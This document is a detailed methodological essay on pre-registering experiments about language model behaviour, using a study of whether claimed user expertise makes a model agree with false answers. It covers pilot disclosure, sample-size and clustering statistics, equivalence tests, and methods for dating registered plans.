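The plan also needs a rule for ties. With three judges and two labels, the majority decides. If the judges can also choose "hedges", all three may give different answers, and the experimenter might count such a reply as not agreeing. In the coding experiment on *Pre-registration*, ten models serve as both subjects and judges. The primary score excludes models' judgments of their own family's work, and the experimenter separately reports how those judgments differ from the rest.

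### Pilot runs and staged plans

Hardly anyone writes a good prompt on the first attempt, so most experimenters will have run a pilot before they deposit a plan. Vaccaro asks them to disclose how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying fifteen versions may be perfectly acceptable, but readers should know how many there were.

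What the experimenter looked at in each version is more informative than the number of versions. An honest entry for the expert experiment might read: "We tried nine wordings on 30 questions that are not in the main set. For seven, we checked only that replies ended with an answer line. For the other two, we compared the expert and control conditions and saw increases of 4 and 11 points. We are registering the wording with the 11-point increase." A reader would know to expect an increase of less than 11 points in the main run, because the chosen wording probably did better partly by luck.

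Hofman and colleagues set a similar limit for researchers who build systems to predict an outcome from data. Before registering, these researchers may check for missing values and the range of each variable, but they should not look at how the variables relate to the outcome.

It can be hard to tell whether a change to the measures fixes the plan or selects for a result. Before the main run of the coding experiment in *Pre-registration*, the experimenter found that none of the 11 original measures of code faults was "active". They replaced the measures, checked that all nine of the new ones tested were active, and logged the change. *Pre-registration* concedes that without the log, the redesign would look like p-hacking. If the old measures had found almost no faults in anyone's code, replacing them was harmless, because they could hardly have shown a difference between the sets of instructions.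 If they had found faults but no such difference, the experimenter was selecting for the result. *Pre-registration* calls the check a "prevalence audit", which suggests the first case, but also describes the new measures as ones that respond to the instructions, which suggests the second. A sentence on what the experimenter had compared would have shown which case applied.

Some decisions have to wait for pilot data, and a staged plan can fix the rule for making them. In Vaccaro's example, a researcher who finds pilot accuracy below 20% adds 500 tokens of context, and one who finds it above 90% switches to harder questions from a backup set. The expert experiment could use these rules, applied to 40 pilot questions in the control condition:

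- If the model gives the false answer in more than 90% of replies, switch to the easier backup list, because there is too little room for an increase.
- If it gives the false answer in fewer than 1% of replies, switch to the harder backup list, because the questions may be too easy for any user to sway it.
- If more than 2% of replies have no answer line, use the second version of the format instruction, which is also in the plan.

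None of these rules depends on the difference between the expert and control conditions, so the experimenter can follow them without favouring the hypothesis.

If-then rules cover only the problems that someone foresaw. For other problems, the experimenter can deposit a dated amendment before the main run, stating what they changed, why, and what data they had seen. The coding experiment had five such amendments, all filed before the main run. In Hofman and colleagues' procedure, researchers register the problem, the data and the measure of success before training a system, and register again before testing it.

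### Registering a set of prompts and models

Critics object that any single configuration is arbitrary, so Vaccaro proposes registering a set of them. In the plan, the experimenter lists every configuration and specifies how to combine the results, then reports the result for each one.

The expert experiment could use five sentences ("I am an expert in this area", "I have worked in this field for twenty years", and so on) and four models, which makes 20 configurations. The rule for combining them depends on the claim:

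- To claim that expertise raises agreement on average, the experimenter tests the average effect once. A hierarchical model, a statistical model that treats the sentences as a sample from a larger population, also estimates how much the effect varies between sentences.
- To claim that it raises agreement whatever the wording, they require even the smallest effect in the set to pass the test.
- To show the whole range, they plot every result in order of size, which researchers call a specification curve. This is a display, so they still need a rule for the verdict, such as a minimum median effect.

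"At least one configuration is significant" is a bad rule, because five independent tests of an effect that doesn't exist will satisfy it 23% of the time. The coding experiment on *Pre-registration* has a mild form of this problem. Its hypothesis counts as supported if a test is significant for all models together, for the reasoning models, or for the others. The two groups contain different models, so their tests are roughly independent, and the chance of a false positive is somewhere between 10% and 15%. That is higher than the 5% in the plan implies, even though the experimenter fixed the rule in advance.

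More sentences help in a way that more replies do not. Let $\tau$ again be the standard deviation of the true effects, now between expert sentences, and $s$ the standard error for each one. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the average over $k$ sentences is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + s^2}{k}}.$$

With five sentences, $\tau$ at four points and $s$ at two, the standard error of the average is 2.0 points. Collecting four times as many replies per sentence halves $s$ but lowers the standard error only to 1.8. Using ten sentences instead lowers it to 1.4 with half as many replies in total. The average can also hide differences in direction between sentences. If it is three points and $\tau$ is four, about 23% of expert sentences reduce agreement, assuming the effects follow a bell curve.

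The formula assumes the sentences are a fair sample of the ways people claim expertise. Thomas and colleagues object to robustness checks for roughly this reason: a result that holds across a hand-picked set puts no limit on the error across everything the researcher could have tried. To avoid favouring sentences that worked in the pilot, the experimenter could ask someone who has not seen the pilot to write 50 sentences, deposit the whole list, and draw ten at random by a method anyone can repeat. Few people will do this for a small study, and those who don't should limit their claim to the sentences they tested.

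### Exploration under a plan

Another objection is that plans stifle exploration. Many of the most interesting facts about models came from people looking for something else. Vaccaro takes this worry seriously but replies that a plan restricts only what researchers may call confirmatory. An experimenter who notices that models agree far more often when the user writes "we think" can report this as exploratory and test it under a new plan. The effect would probably be real, since Seo and colleagues found that presenting a false answer as one shared by the user and the model lowered accuracy by 29 points, the largest drop in their study.

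A psychologist who finds something unexpected may need months and a new grant to confirm it, while someone testing an AI model can write a new plan and run it on fresh questions within a day or two.

Some work needs no plan. A complete transcript is enough to show that a model has done something at least once, such as giving dangerous instructions, however long the tester searched for it. The search matters when the claim is about how often the model does it or what makes it more likely.

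### Three templates

Vaccaro's template is the most thorough of the three on the choices an experimenter could exploit. It has fields for models, verbatim prompts, pilot history, judge models, exclusions, staged decisions and sets of configurations, and researchers must confirm that they have not begun collecting data. Vaccaro admits that this confirmation guarantees nothing, but argues that it makes a lie more damaging to the researcher's reputation. The template suits anyone testing a behavioural hypothesis on existing models, including the experimenter in the running example. Filling it in takes some time, and Vaccaro concedes that researchers will occasionally have to report an analysis they no longer think is best.

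Thomas and colleagues adapted AsPredicted's eight questions for experiments with language models. The questions cover whether data already exist, the hypothesis, the dependent variable (the quantity to measure), the conditions, the analyses, the exclusions, the sample size, and anything else. In their version, the dependent variable is a formula over valid outputs, the conditions entry includes the full configuration, and the sample size entry includes a named dataset version. The form takes an afternoon or less to complete and suits a single, simple test.

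The adapted form assumes a final test on an unreleased model, which affects two of the entries. The original form first asks whether the researcher has already collected data, and the copy for the Open Science Framework, a public repository for research plans, marks "Yes" as a discouraged answer (*Preregistration Template from AsPredicted.org*). A "no" has to be true if the model is unreleased, but readers must take the researcher's word for it if the model is already public. The adapted form also has no separate entry for pilot history, which matters less if nobody could have tuned the prompts on the final model. An experimenter who uses the form with an existing model should put the pilot history under "anything else", along with the details of any judge.

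*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) covers a whole evaluation project in six phases: goals, evaluation design, project plan, data collection, analysis, and conclusions. The team deposits its plan at step 3.2, publicly or privately, and completes the registration at step 6.4 with a final report that explains any departures from the plan. Much of the protocol is project management, such as listing resources, anticipating risks and circulating a draft for comment. Teams also separate the purpose of the project (say, deciding whether a hospital should use a chatbot) from its technical objective (measuring how often the chatbot defers to doctors who are wrong).

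The protocol is looser than the other two at the point where p-hacking usually happens. The team runs pilot tests at step 4.1, after the deposit, and may then adjust the protocol if it documents the changes. At step 5.1, the team explores the main data and adjusts the analysis plan before running the planned analysis at step 5.2. If the team noticed at step 5.1 that the expert sentence worked only on history questions, it could narrow the analysis to those. A reader could find the change by comparing the plan with the final report, but the 5% limit would no longer apply. For a confirmatory test, it would be safer to run the pilot before step 3.2 and label any analysis that starts at step 5.1 as exploratory.

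Carro and colleagues recommend PREP-Eval particularly to small and medium-sized teams without an established procedure, and for results that others will use as evidence, as in an audit. They advise against it for evaluations on very short timelines, purely exploratory work, and routine evaluations whose methods are already standard. They also consider it less suitable for studies of how people perform with AI assistance. It would be a lot of work for one person with one question about one model. The six worked examples don't yet show how well it performs, since five apply it to completed studies and the sixth is hypothetical.

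AISI, by contrast, adopted what it calls "preregistration" because its deadlines are short. Before getting access to a model, its staff write, review and approve the experiments and draft the report, including the kinds of headline claims they expect to make. This leaves less to do in the days or weeks before a release. AISI describes an internal process and does not mention a public deposit.

AISI's plans also leave out the final prompts and settings. They describe how AISI will tune these once testing begins, and AISI keeps its tuning tasks separate from its scoring tasks. This makes sense for measuring the most a model can do, because a tester who stops at a mediocre prompt will underestimate the model. But in the expert experiment, the same exemption would let the experimenter keep rewriting the expert sentence until the model gave in.

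## Sample size, stopping and the rule for calling a result null

In the expert experiment, the model answers 200 questions ten times in each condition, for 2,000 replies per condition. These are less informative than 2,000 independent replies would be, because repeating a prompt averages out only the randomness of each run. Replies also vary with the question, the wording of the prompt and the model.

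### What the replies are a sample of

Someone who asked for the capital of Australia a thousand times with the expert sentence and a thousand times without it would learn very precisely how the sentence affects that question, but almost nothing about how it affects a chemistry question. *Experimental Design and Analysis for AI Researchers*, a conference tutorial by Hermann, Hu and Mozer, distinguishes fixed factors, whose particular values interest the experimenter, from random factors, whose values are sampled from a larger set. In the expert experiment, the model and the expert sentence are fixed, while the questions and runs are random. The result therefore extends to similar questions, but not to other models or other ways of claiming expertise.

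The opposite mistake is to send each prompt only once. Replies to the same prompt can vary by chance, so an experimenter with one reply per wording may attribute that variation to the wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares this to the "fixed-effect fallacy" in psychology, where researchers treat a random sample of materials as the whole set.

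In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured how much each source of variation contributes. Three judge models rated 141 replies to prompts from a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreement between judges over particular replies for another 16.7%. Rewording the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5%, but these rewordings kept the task the same, whereas a sentence that changes what the user claims does not. In this application and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Adding items makes this worse, because the confidence interval narrows around the result from the particular judge and prompt chosen.

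Messing's correction is too cautious for a claim only about a fixed panel of judges, so the experimenter has to state in the plan whether the claim is limited to that panel. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, include this choice in their statistical models. According to the trade outlet Executive Gov, they separate benchmark accuracy, the score on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, an estimate for the wider population of similar questions.

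### How many replies

Suppose the model gives the user's false answer in 20% of control replies, and the experimenter wants to detect a rise to 25%. They want 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If all replies were independent, they would need

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.25 \times 0.75)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

replies per condition. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power, and the second bracket adds up the variances of a yes-or-no reply in the two conditions.

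Ten replies to one question aren't independent, because the model finds some questions easier to hold firm on than others. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, is the share of the total variance that lies between questions. With $m$ replies per question, the variance of the average grows by the design effect,

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's work on surveys in 1965. For ten replies and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The experimenter then needs about 6,000 replies per condition, ten from each of 600 questions. If they ignored the correlation, their confidence interval would be less than half as wide as it should be.

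The correlation varies widely between experiments. Joshi, Sharma and colleagues, in *Sticks and Stones*, found 0.51 when they tested praise and threats in prompts on reasoning benchmarks. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when chatbots name individual people, reports 0.258, so its 2,400 replies to 120 prompts carry as much information as 407 independent ones. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), which tested errors in an agent's own memory store, the correlation was only 0.077, but with ten runs per fact it raised the required sample from 97 to 164 runs per group.

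Even a low correlation between observations of the same item can greatly reduce the effective sample size when each item supplies many observations. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages bias a model's judgments, reports a correlation of 0.066, but with about 133 observations per item, its 8,387 observations are equivalent to roughly 870 independent ones.

Repeating a question also soon stops adding much information. If replies to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, ten of them give as much information as $10/5.5 = 1.8$ independent replies, and a million give about as much as two.

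Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to make replies vary less. Miller uses the example of true-or-false questions on which the model's chance of being right ranges evenly from 0 to 1. At normal temperature, the variance between questions is 1/12, and the randomness of single replies adds 1/6, which repeating the questions can average away. At temperature zero, the model is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. The variance between questions rises to 1/4, the same total as before, and repeating the questions removes none of it.

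### Using the same questions in both conditions

The figure of 600 questions assumes that each condition has its own set. The expert experiment uses the same questions in both conditions and analyses the difference for each question, so a question on which the model often gives way adds little noise. Hermann and colleagues illustrate how much pairing can matter with ten invented scores, five for each of two models, averaging 51 and 41. The p-value is 0.53 when the scores are treated as unrelated groups, but 0.003 when they are treated as matched pairs in which one model is always ahead by 5 to 15 points.

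Miller gives a sample-size formula for paired designs. Adapted to two conditions with $K$ replies per question in each, it is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_E^2/K + \sigma_C^2/K\right)}{\delta^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of questions and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. The term $\omega^2$ is the variance of the true expert-minus-control difference from one question to the next, and $\sigma_E^2$ and $\sigma_C^2$ are the variances among replies to the same question. The table applies the formula to the running example, with ten replies per question and an intraclass correlation of 0.5. The first column is the correlation between a question's agreement rates in the two conditions.

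| Correlation between conditions | Questions needed to detect 5 points | Replies per condition | Smallest rise detectable with 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 6,000 | 8.7 points |
| 0.5 | 330 | 3,300 | 6.4 points |
| 0.8 | 165 | 1,650 | 4.5 points |
| 0.9 | 110 | 1,100 | 3.7 points |

The planned 200 questions are enough if the correlation is at least 0.74. That seems likely because the prompts differ by only one sentence, but the experimenter can check in a pilot. A script can print the standard deviation of the differences and hide their average, so nobody learns the direction of the result.

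Even then, the 80% is only the chance that the confidence interval excludes zero. The plan also requires an estimate of at least five points before the experimenter may call the hypothesis supported. If the true effect is exactly five points, the estimate will fall short about half the time. With a sample that only just gives 80% power, the true effect would have to be about 6.5 points for the experimenter to have an 80% chance of calling the hypothesis supported.

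Pairing also reduces the number of questions needed to compare models. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found a median reduction by a factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, although Miller's sample-size formula is paired. Kotawala also warns about the common shortcut of taking a sample size for unpaired groups from a calculator such as G\*Power and multiplying it by one minus the correlation to allow for pairing. In Kotawala's example, this gives 515 questions when the right answer is 1,028.

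Multiplying the size of a paired sample by the ordinary design effect is also a mistake, because it corrects in the wrong direction. *Who Gets Named* notes this for its comparisons between models that all answered the same prompts.

Researchers appear to disagree about whether repeated runs are worthwhile. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that on most benchmarks the randomness of replies adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging over repeated runs together cut the smallest detectable difference between two typical models from 11 points to between 2 and 4. On a multiple-choice benchmark, Messing found that asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget on more questions and then on more prompts.

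Messing measured a score, where most of the noise comes from how hard the questions are, whereas Wang measured differences, from which pairing has already removed much of that noise. The expert experiment also measures a difference, so repeating questions will help, but new questions still give more information per request. Repetition therefore makes sense when good questions are scarce. With a correlation of 0.8 between conditions, one reply to each of 656 questions has the same power as ten replies to each of 165, with 40% as many requests.

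### Clustered questions and small samples

The planned analysis averages the ten replies to each question before running the test, which accounts for the repeated replies but not for similarities between questions. If the dataset has five questions about each of 40 countries, the expert sentence may work on all the questions about Australia or on none.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. It starts with the ordinary formula and adds a term for each pair of questions in the same group. For paired differences $D_{i,c}$, where $i$ is the question and $c$ the group, it is

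$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i}(D_{i,c}-\bar{D})(D_{j,c}-\bar{D})}.$$

If questions in a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the ordinary one. The test was therefore about as informative as 1,030 unrelated questions. On another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

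How the experimenter groups the questions can also change the result. Kotawala compared nine pairs of neighbouring models on a leaderboard with 12,032 questions. When the questions were treated as unrelated, four of the gaps between models were too small for a test of that size to detect reliably. Grouping the questions by their 14 subjects raised the number to six, splitting each subject in two gave five, and grouping by difficulty gave all nine. An experimenter who hadn't named the groups in the plan could choose the grouping that gave the result they preferred.

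Miller's formulas also assume that the averages follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a position paper on the central limit theorem, accepts this assumption for thousands of questions but argues that with fewer than a few hundred, the method usually understates the uncertainty, often dramatically. The expert experiment has 200 questions, which is close to that threshold, so a sign-flip permutation test is a sensible check. If the expert sentence has no effect, each question's difference could as easily have had the opposite sign. A script therefore flips the signs at random thousands of times and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real one. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a free software library that runs this test and calculates clustered intervals and power.

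### Several hypotheses

The expert experiment has one primary outcome, so it needs no correction for multiple tests. If the experimenter treated each of 20 combinations of sentence and model as a separate hypothesis, they could expect one false positive at the 5% significance threshold even if expertise had no effect anywhere. The Bonferroni correction divides that threshold by the number of tests, so each test would need a p-value below 0.25%. Keeping 80% power would then take about 1.9 times as many questions.

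Holm's method gives the same protection and rejects at least as many hypotheses. The experimenter sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 5% divided by 20, the next with 5% divided by 19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Joshi and colleagues used it on four hypotheses they had specified in advance. Praise and threats each lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 1.4 points compared with a neutral prompt, and the correction raised their p-values from about 0.02 to about 0.06.

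Experimenters should correct for every comparison they made, including those they don't report. Chandrahas reanalysed a published ranking of nine models, which implies 36 pairwise comparisons even if readers look only at the eight gaps between adjacent models. After Holm's correction, three of those eight gaps were no longer significant. But an experimenter who claims an effect only if all 20 tests succeed needs no correction, since a single failure rules out the claim.

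### Looking at the results early

An experimenter who watches the replies come in may want to stop as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05. If they look five times, at equal intervals, and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive is about 14%. That is less than the 23% for five independent tests, because each look includes all the earlier data.

An experimenter can look early and still keep the 5% limit. Testing at the 1% level on each of five looks would be enough, because the five risks cannot add up to more than 5%. Those risks overlap because the looks share data, so the threshold can be slightly looser. The statistician Stuart Pocock worked it out for clinical trials in the 1970s. In the expert experiment, the plan could read: "We put the questions in random order and test after 40, 80, 120, 160 and 200 of them. We stop and report an effect if the p-value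 is below 0.0158 at any look. Otherwise we continue to 200." Keeping the original power would raise the maximum number of questions by roughly a fifth. An experiment that stops early also tends to overestimate the effect, because a lucky run of data triggers the stop.

Kotawala describes an e-process for researchers who want to check their results after every question. It works like a bet against the hypothesis of no effect: the stake grows when the data favour an effect and shrinks when they don't. If there is no effect, the stake does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 5%, however often anyone checks. On the leaderboard with 12,032 questions, using the e-process multiplied the required sample size by 2.15.

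Short experiments rarely need either method, because six thousand brief replies may take an afternoon and the experimenter can wait for them all. Checking results early makes more sense when each run is a long task that costs several dollars.

### When a result counts as null

As Hermann and colleagues stress, failing to reject a hypothesis is different from accepting it. To call a result null, the experimenter has to show that the effect is smaller than a stated size.

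The smallest effect of interest is the smallest difference that would matter. The experimenter might base it on consequences. If users of a service suggest a wrong answer a million times a day, a difference of three percentage points would mean 30,000 extra endorsements of a falsehood each day. The experimenter might also base it on the effects in dispute. The expert plan uses a margin of five points, but earlier studies of claimed expertise found differences of at most two to four, so that margin would treat nearly all of them as negligible. An experimenter who wanted to settle that disagreement would need a tighter margin, such as three.

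The equivalence test starts from the assumption that the effect is at least as large as the margin, rather than zero, and checks whether the data rule this out. With a margin of three points, the experimenter runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against an increase of three points or more and one against a decrease of three points or more, and both must succeed. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and +3. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% on its own side. The original plan's rule, that the whole 95% interval must lie below five points, checks only for an increase.

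Suppose the observed difference is 0.4 points. If the standard error is 1.2, the 90% interval is

$$0.4 \pm 1.645 \times 1.2 = (-1.6,\ 2.4),$$

which lies inside the margin. The experimenter can report that any effect is smaller than three points. If the standard error is 3.0, the interval runs from −4.5 to 5.3 and the result is inconclusive. An ordinary significance test would describe the two experiments in the same words, "no significant difference".

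The second experiment could not have produced a null verdict, because its interval is 9.9 points wide and the margins are only six points apart. The experimenter could have worked this out before sending any prompts. If the correlation between conditions is 0.8, a standard error of 3.0 corresponds to about 50 questions, and a standard error of 1.2 corresponds to about 330. With 330 questions, the chance of a null verdict when the true effect is zero is only 61%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 460 questions, nearly three times as many as the experimenter needed to detect a five-point rise.

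The plan must fix the margin, because someone who has already seen an interval ending at 2.4 can call the result null by choosing 2.5, or not null by choosing 2. It should also allow for a result that is both statistically significant and null. An estimate of 1.5 points with a standard error of 0.5 shows an effect that is real but too small to matter. Joshi and colleagues came close to an equivalence test when they reported that their 95% interval for the difference between praise and threats, −0.34 to 0.42 points, excluded the differences of two to five points found in earlier work.

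Some researchers defend a null result by calculating the power their experiment had to detect the effect they observed. The p-value already determines that power, so calculating it adds no information. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) instead reports the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true difference the design would have found 80% of the time.

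Bayes factors offer another way to support a null. A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than another. Suppose one hypothesis is that the effect is exactly zero, and the other is that it follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation $g$. For an observed difference $d$ with standard error $s$, the factor in favour of zero is

$$BF_{01} = \sqrt{1 + \frac{g^2}{s^2}}\;\exp\!\left[-\frac{d^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{s^2} - \frac{1}{s^2+g^2}\right)\right].$$

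With $g$ at five points, the precise experiment gives 4.1, meaning that the data are about four times as likely if the effect is zero as they are under the alternative. The imprecise one gives 1.9, which is hardly evidence. Doubling $g$ to ten points raises the first figure to 7.9, because the alternative now puts more probability on large effects that didn't occur. Because the result depends on $g$, an experimenter who uses a Bayes factor must put $g$ in the plan, just as they would a margin.

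The equivalence test is probably the better choice for most behavioural experiments, because readers usually want to know whether the effect is small. Almost any change to a prompt will shift a model's answers slightly, so an effect of exactly zero is hard to believe, and with enough data a Bayes factor will reject zero over a difference of half a point.

### Plans without a significance test

Some critics think research on AI behaviour would gain more from estimating and predicting effects. Vaccaro replies that a plan need not centre on a significance test. The critics are right that testing is the habit, since templates tend to ask for a hypothesis and a test. But estimates are as open to abuse as p-values. If an experimenter tries ten expert sentences that do nothing, measures each with a standard error of 1.2 points and publishes the largest estimate, they will report an effect of 1.8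 points on average, and adding a confidence interval does not correct for the selection.

A registered plan for an estimate could read: "We will report the average difference in agreement and its 95% interval, whatever they are, and give no verdict. We will add questions in file order until the standard error falls below one point, or until we reach 600. The script that checks the standard error will not display the difference." This stopping rule depends on precision, so the experimenter can't stop when the effect happens to look large.

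The need for a date is even clearer with a forecast, which is worthless if the forecaster already knows the answer. Before the run, the experimenter might deposit a 70% probability that the measured difference will be below three points, 20% that it will be between three and five, and 10% that it will be above five. A colleague who expects expertise to matter deposits 20%, 30% and 50%. They agree to use the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between each probability and the outcome (1 for the range that occurred, 0 for the others), so lower is better. If the measured difference is 0.4 points, the experimenter scores $0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.14$ and the colleague scores 0.98. One forecast could be a lucky guess, so it would be better for each of them to deposit one for each of the 20 combinations of sentence and model and compare their average scores.

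## Dated deposits as proof of order and of priority

A date on a document can help establish order, meaning that the experimenter wrote the plan before collecting the data. It can also help establish priority, meaning that the experimenter had an idea or a result before somebody else did.

Priority is easier to establish, because dating methods show that a document existed by a certain time. If one researcher can prove that their report existed by 3 March and a rival can produce nothing older than June, the first researcher has a good claim to priority. Order is harder to prove because a timestamp doesn't show how long a file existed before it was stamped. If the plan for the expert experiment is stamped 09:00 and the data file 11:00, the data may still have existed since 08:00, however secure the stamps are.

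### A sealed forecast

Many dating methods use a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. The usual function, SHA-256, turns any file into 64 characters. Nobody has found a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover a file from its hash except by guessing.

Suppose the experimenter predicts that the expert sentence will raise agreement by two percentage points and wants to date the prediction without revealing it. They save a file containing only the character 2 and publish its hash, which begins d4735e3a. After the run they reveal the file, and anyone can hash it and compare. If they falsely claimed to have predicted three points, the hash of their file would begin 4e074085 and would not match the published one.

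A rival could work out the hidden prediction by hashing every whole number from 0 to 100, which takes a fraction of a second, and seeing which hash matches. The experimenter should therefore add a long random string, called a salt, to the file before hashing it, and reveal the salt along with the prediction. A complete plan is usually too long to guess, unless it is a standard form with only one unknown entry.

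### Who vouches for the date

A hash carries no date of its own, so somebody has to record when it appeared.

On the Open Science Framework (OSF), the experimenter fills in a form or uploads a plan, and the registry saves a frozen copy, dated by the registry's own clock. AsPredicted does much the same with the answers to its eight questions, after asking all the named authors to approve the entry. Neither site lets the authors edit the frozen copy.

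Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, accepts almost any research file. It gives each deposit a DOI, a permanent identifier that works as a link. A new version gets a new DOI, and the old version stays available. Depositors enter the publication date shown at the top of the record, so the creation time that the server records is better evidence of the order of events.

Readers should also check which files the DOI covers. *No Free Signal* (2026) reports a null result on whether a simulated population does better when the signalling rules around a fixed language model evolve. The description lists the paper, code and data, but the deposit contains only an 800 kB PDF. The record links to a separate software repository, which the owner can still change. It also gives an MD5 hash of the PDF. This older type of hash can detect a damaged download, but an author could prepare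 two versions in advance that share the same hash.

Preprint servers date every version of a paper and keep the old ones public. This makes a preprint good evidence of priority, although people rarely post plans as preprints. A forum post also gets a date, but on many forums the author can edit the text later without a visible trace. Saving a copy in a web archive on the same day solves that problem.

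Programmers often use git, a system that records successive versions of their files. Each saved version, called a commit, has a hash that depends on the files, the date and the previous commit, so altering an old plan changes the hash of every commit after it. But git takes the date from the author's computer, and the author can set it to anything. They can also rebuild the history around a different plan, as long as nobody else has a copy. A tag is a label on a commit, and the owner can move it. Signing a commit shows who made it but not when. A commit therefore becomes evidence of the date once somebody else has it or its hash, for example after the author uploads it to a public site or prints the hash in a preprint.

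*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) uses a git commit to date its plans and describes the timestamp as immutable, which is too strong. Elsewhere it uses more careful wording, calling the timestamp "a record, not a gate". The researchers had written a script to block the paper until certain conditions were met, but when they checked in September, none of the project's settings files activated it.

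Some researchers use "pre-registered" for files that never left their own computer. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) defines the term as a file with a local time and a recorded hash, and states that no outside registry was involved. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) lists hashes and file times for 16 planning documents covering 17 stages, and acknowledges that depositing them now can't prove when they were written. Some dates inside those documents are a day behind the file times because the author used local time for one and universal time for the other. Both studies disclose these problems, but anyone can change a file's time with a single command, so the file times can't reassure a reader who doubts the author.

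RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, describes how to get a signed timestamp. The experimenter's computer hashes the plan and sends only the hash to a timestamping authority, which is usually a company. The authority adds the current time, signs the result with its private key and sends it back. Anyone with the plan, the signed stamp and the authority's certificate can check that the stamp is valid and matches the plan. However, the authority could backdate a stamp.

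OpenTimestamps removes the need to trust one company by using Bitcoin, whose public record thousands of computers keep and check. Putting every hash into that record separately would be expensive, so OpenTimestamps servers, called calendars, combine many hashes in a Merkle tree. With four documents whose hashes are $h_1$ to $h_4$, a calendar computes

$$h_{12} = H(h_1, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3, h_4), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{12}, h_{34}),$$

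where $H$ hashes two values joined together. Only the root goes into the Bitcoin record. The owner of the third document keeps $h_4$ and $h_{12}$ as proof. To check it, a reader hashes the document to get $h_3$, combines that with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, combines the result with $h_{12}$, and compares the answer with the published root. A tree of a million documents needs only 20 hashes per proof.

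The times in the Bitcoin record can be off by an hour or two, which matters if the experiment takes ten minutes. An RFC 3161 stamp gives the time to the second, so it makes sense to use both.

| Method | Who vouches for the date | Can the author backdate it? | What the public can see | If the author withdraws it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSF entry | The registry | No | The plan, at once or after an embargo of up to four years | The title, the authors and a withdrawal notice remain |
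| AsPredicted entry | The registry | No | Nothing until an author releases it | An unreleased plan simply stays hidden |
| Zenodo deposit | The repository | The displayed publication date, but not the server's creation time | The description, and the files unless the author restricts them | The DOI leads to a notice of removal |
| Preprint | The preprint server | No | Every version | Earlier versions usually stay readable |
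| Forum post | The forum's operators | Rarely the date, but often the text | The post as it now stands | The page may vanish, except for archived copies |
| Git commit or tag | The author, until someone else has a copy | Yes | Whatever the author uploads | The author can delete it, but other people's copies survive |
| RFC 3161 stamp | The timestamping authority | Only with the authority's help or its stolen key | Nothing | Nobody need know it existed |
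| OpenTimestamps | The Bitcoin network | Not in practice | A root that reveals nothing about the plan | The root stays, but nobody can connect it with the plan |

### Running first and registering afterwards

van Miltenburg and colleagues describe a registry's time stamp as evidence that researchers made the relevant decisions before carrying out the study. It is much weaker evidence when the study takes a few minutes.

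*norregel* (2026), a benchmark of dated figures in Norwegian law, gives an unusually exact timeline. Zenodo published its plan at 16:18:04 universal time on 16 October 2026. A model answered the first pilot request at 16:31:39, and the main runs began at 16:45:40. Only the first time comes from a third party; the others come from the study's own logs. The compression study was just as quick, taking about 15 minutes to run both pilots and write both verdicts. Within two hours, someone could run an experiment like that, write a plan to fit the results, deposit it and run everything again, producing genuine logs dated after the deposit.

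The *norregel* deposit also left out the list of models, which its plan required to appear in a new public version before any result. The researchers saved the list to their own repository ten seconds before the first benchmark log, but didn't publish it until the next day, after they had run the models and analysed the results. They published it before releasing any results and recorded the delay as a departure from the plan. Because the outside date doesn't cover the list, readers have to trust that nobody removed a model with an awkward score.

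Researchers can easily compare a plan's date with the wrong event. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, says that its OSF entry preceded the preprint. But the data for almost any study also precede the preprint, so a researcher could write the plan after seeing the data and still truthfully say this. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), which measures the internal geometry of a language model, claims that the researchers froze the plan before they *inspected* the measurements. That would be enough to prevent p-hacking, but a timestamp can't show whether anyone had already looked at the measurements.

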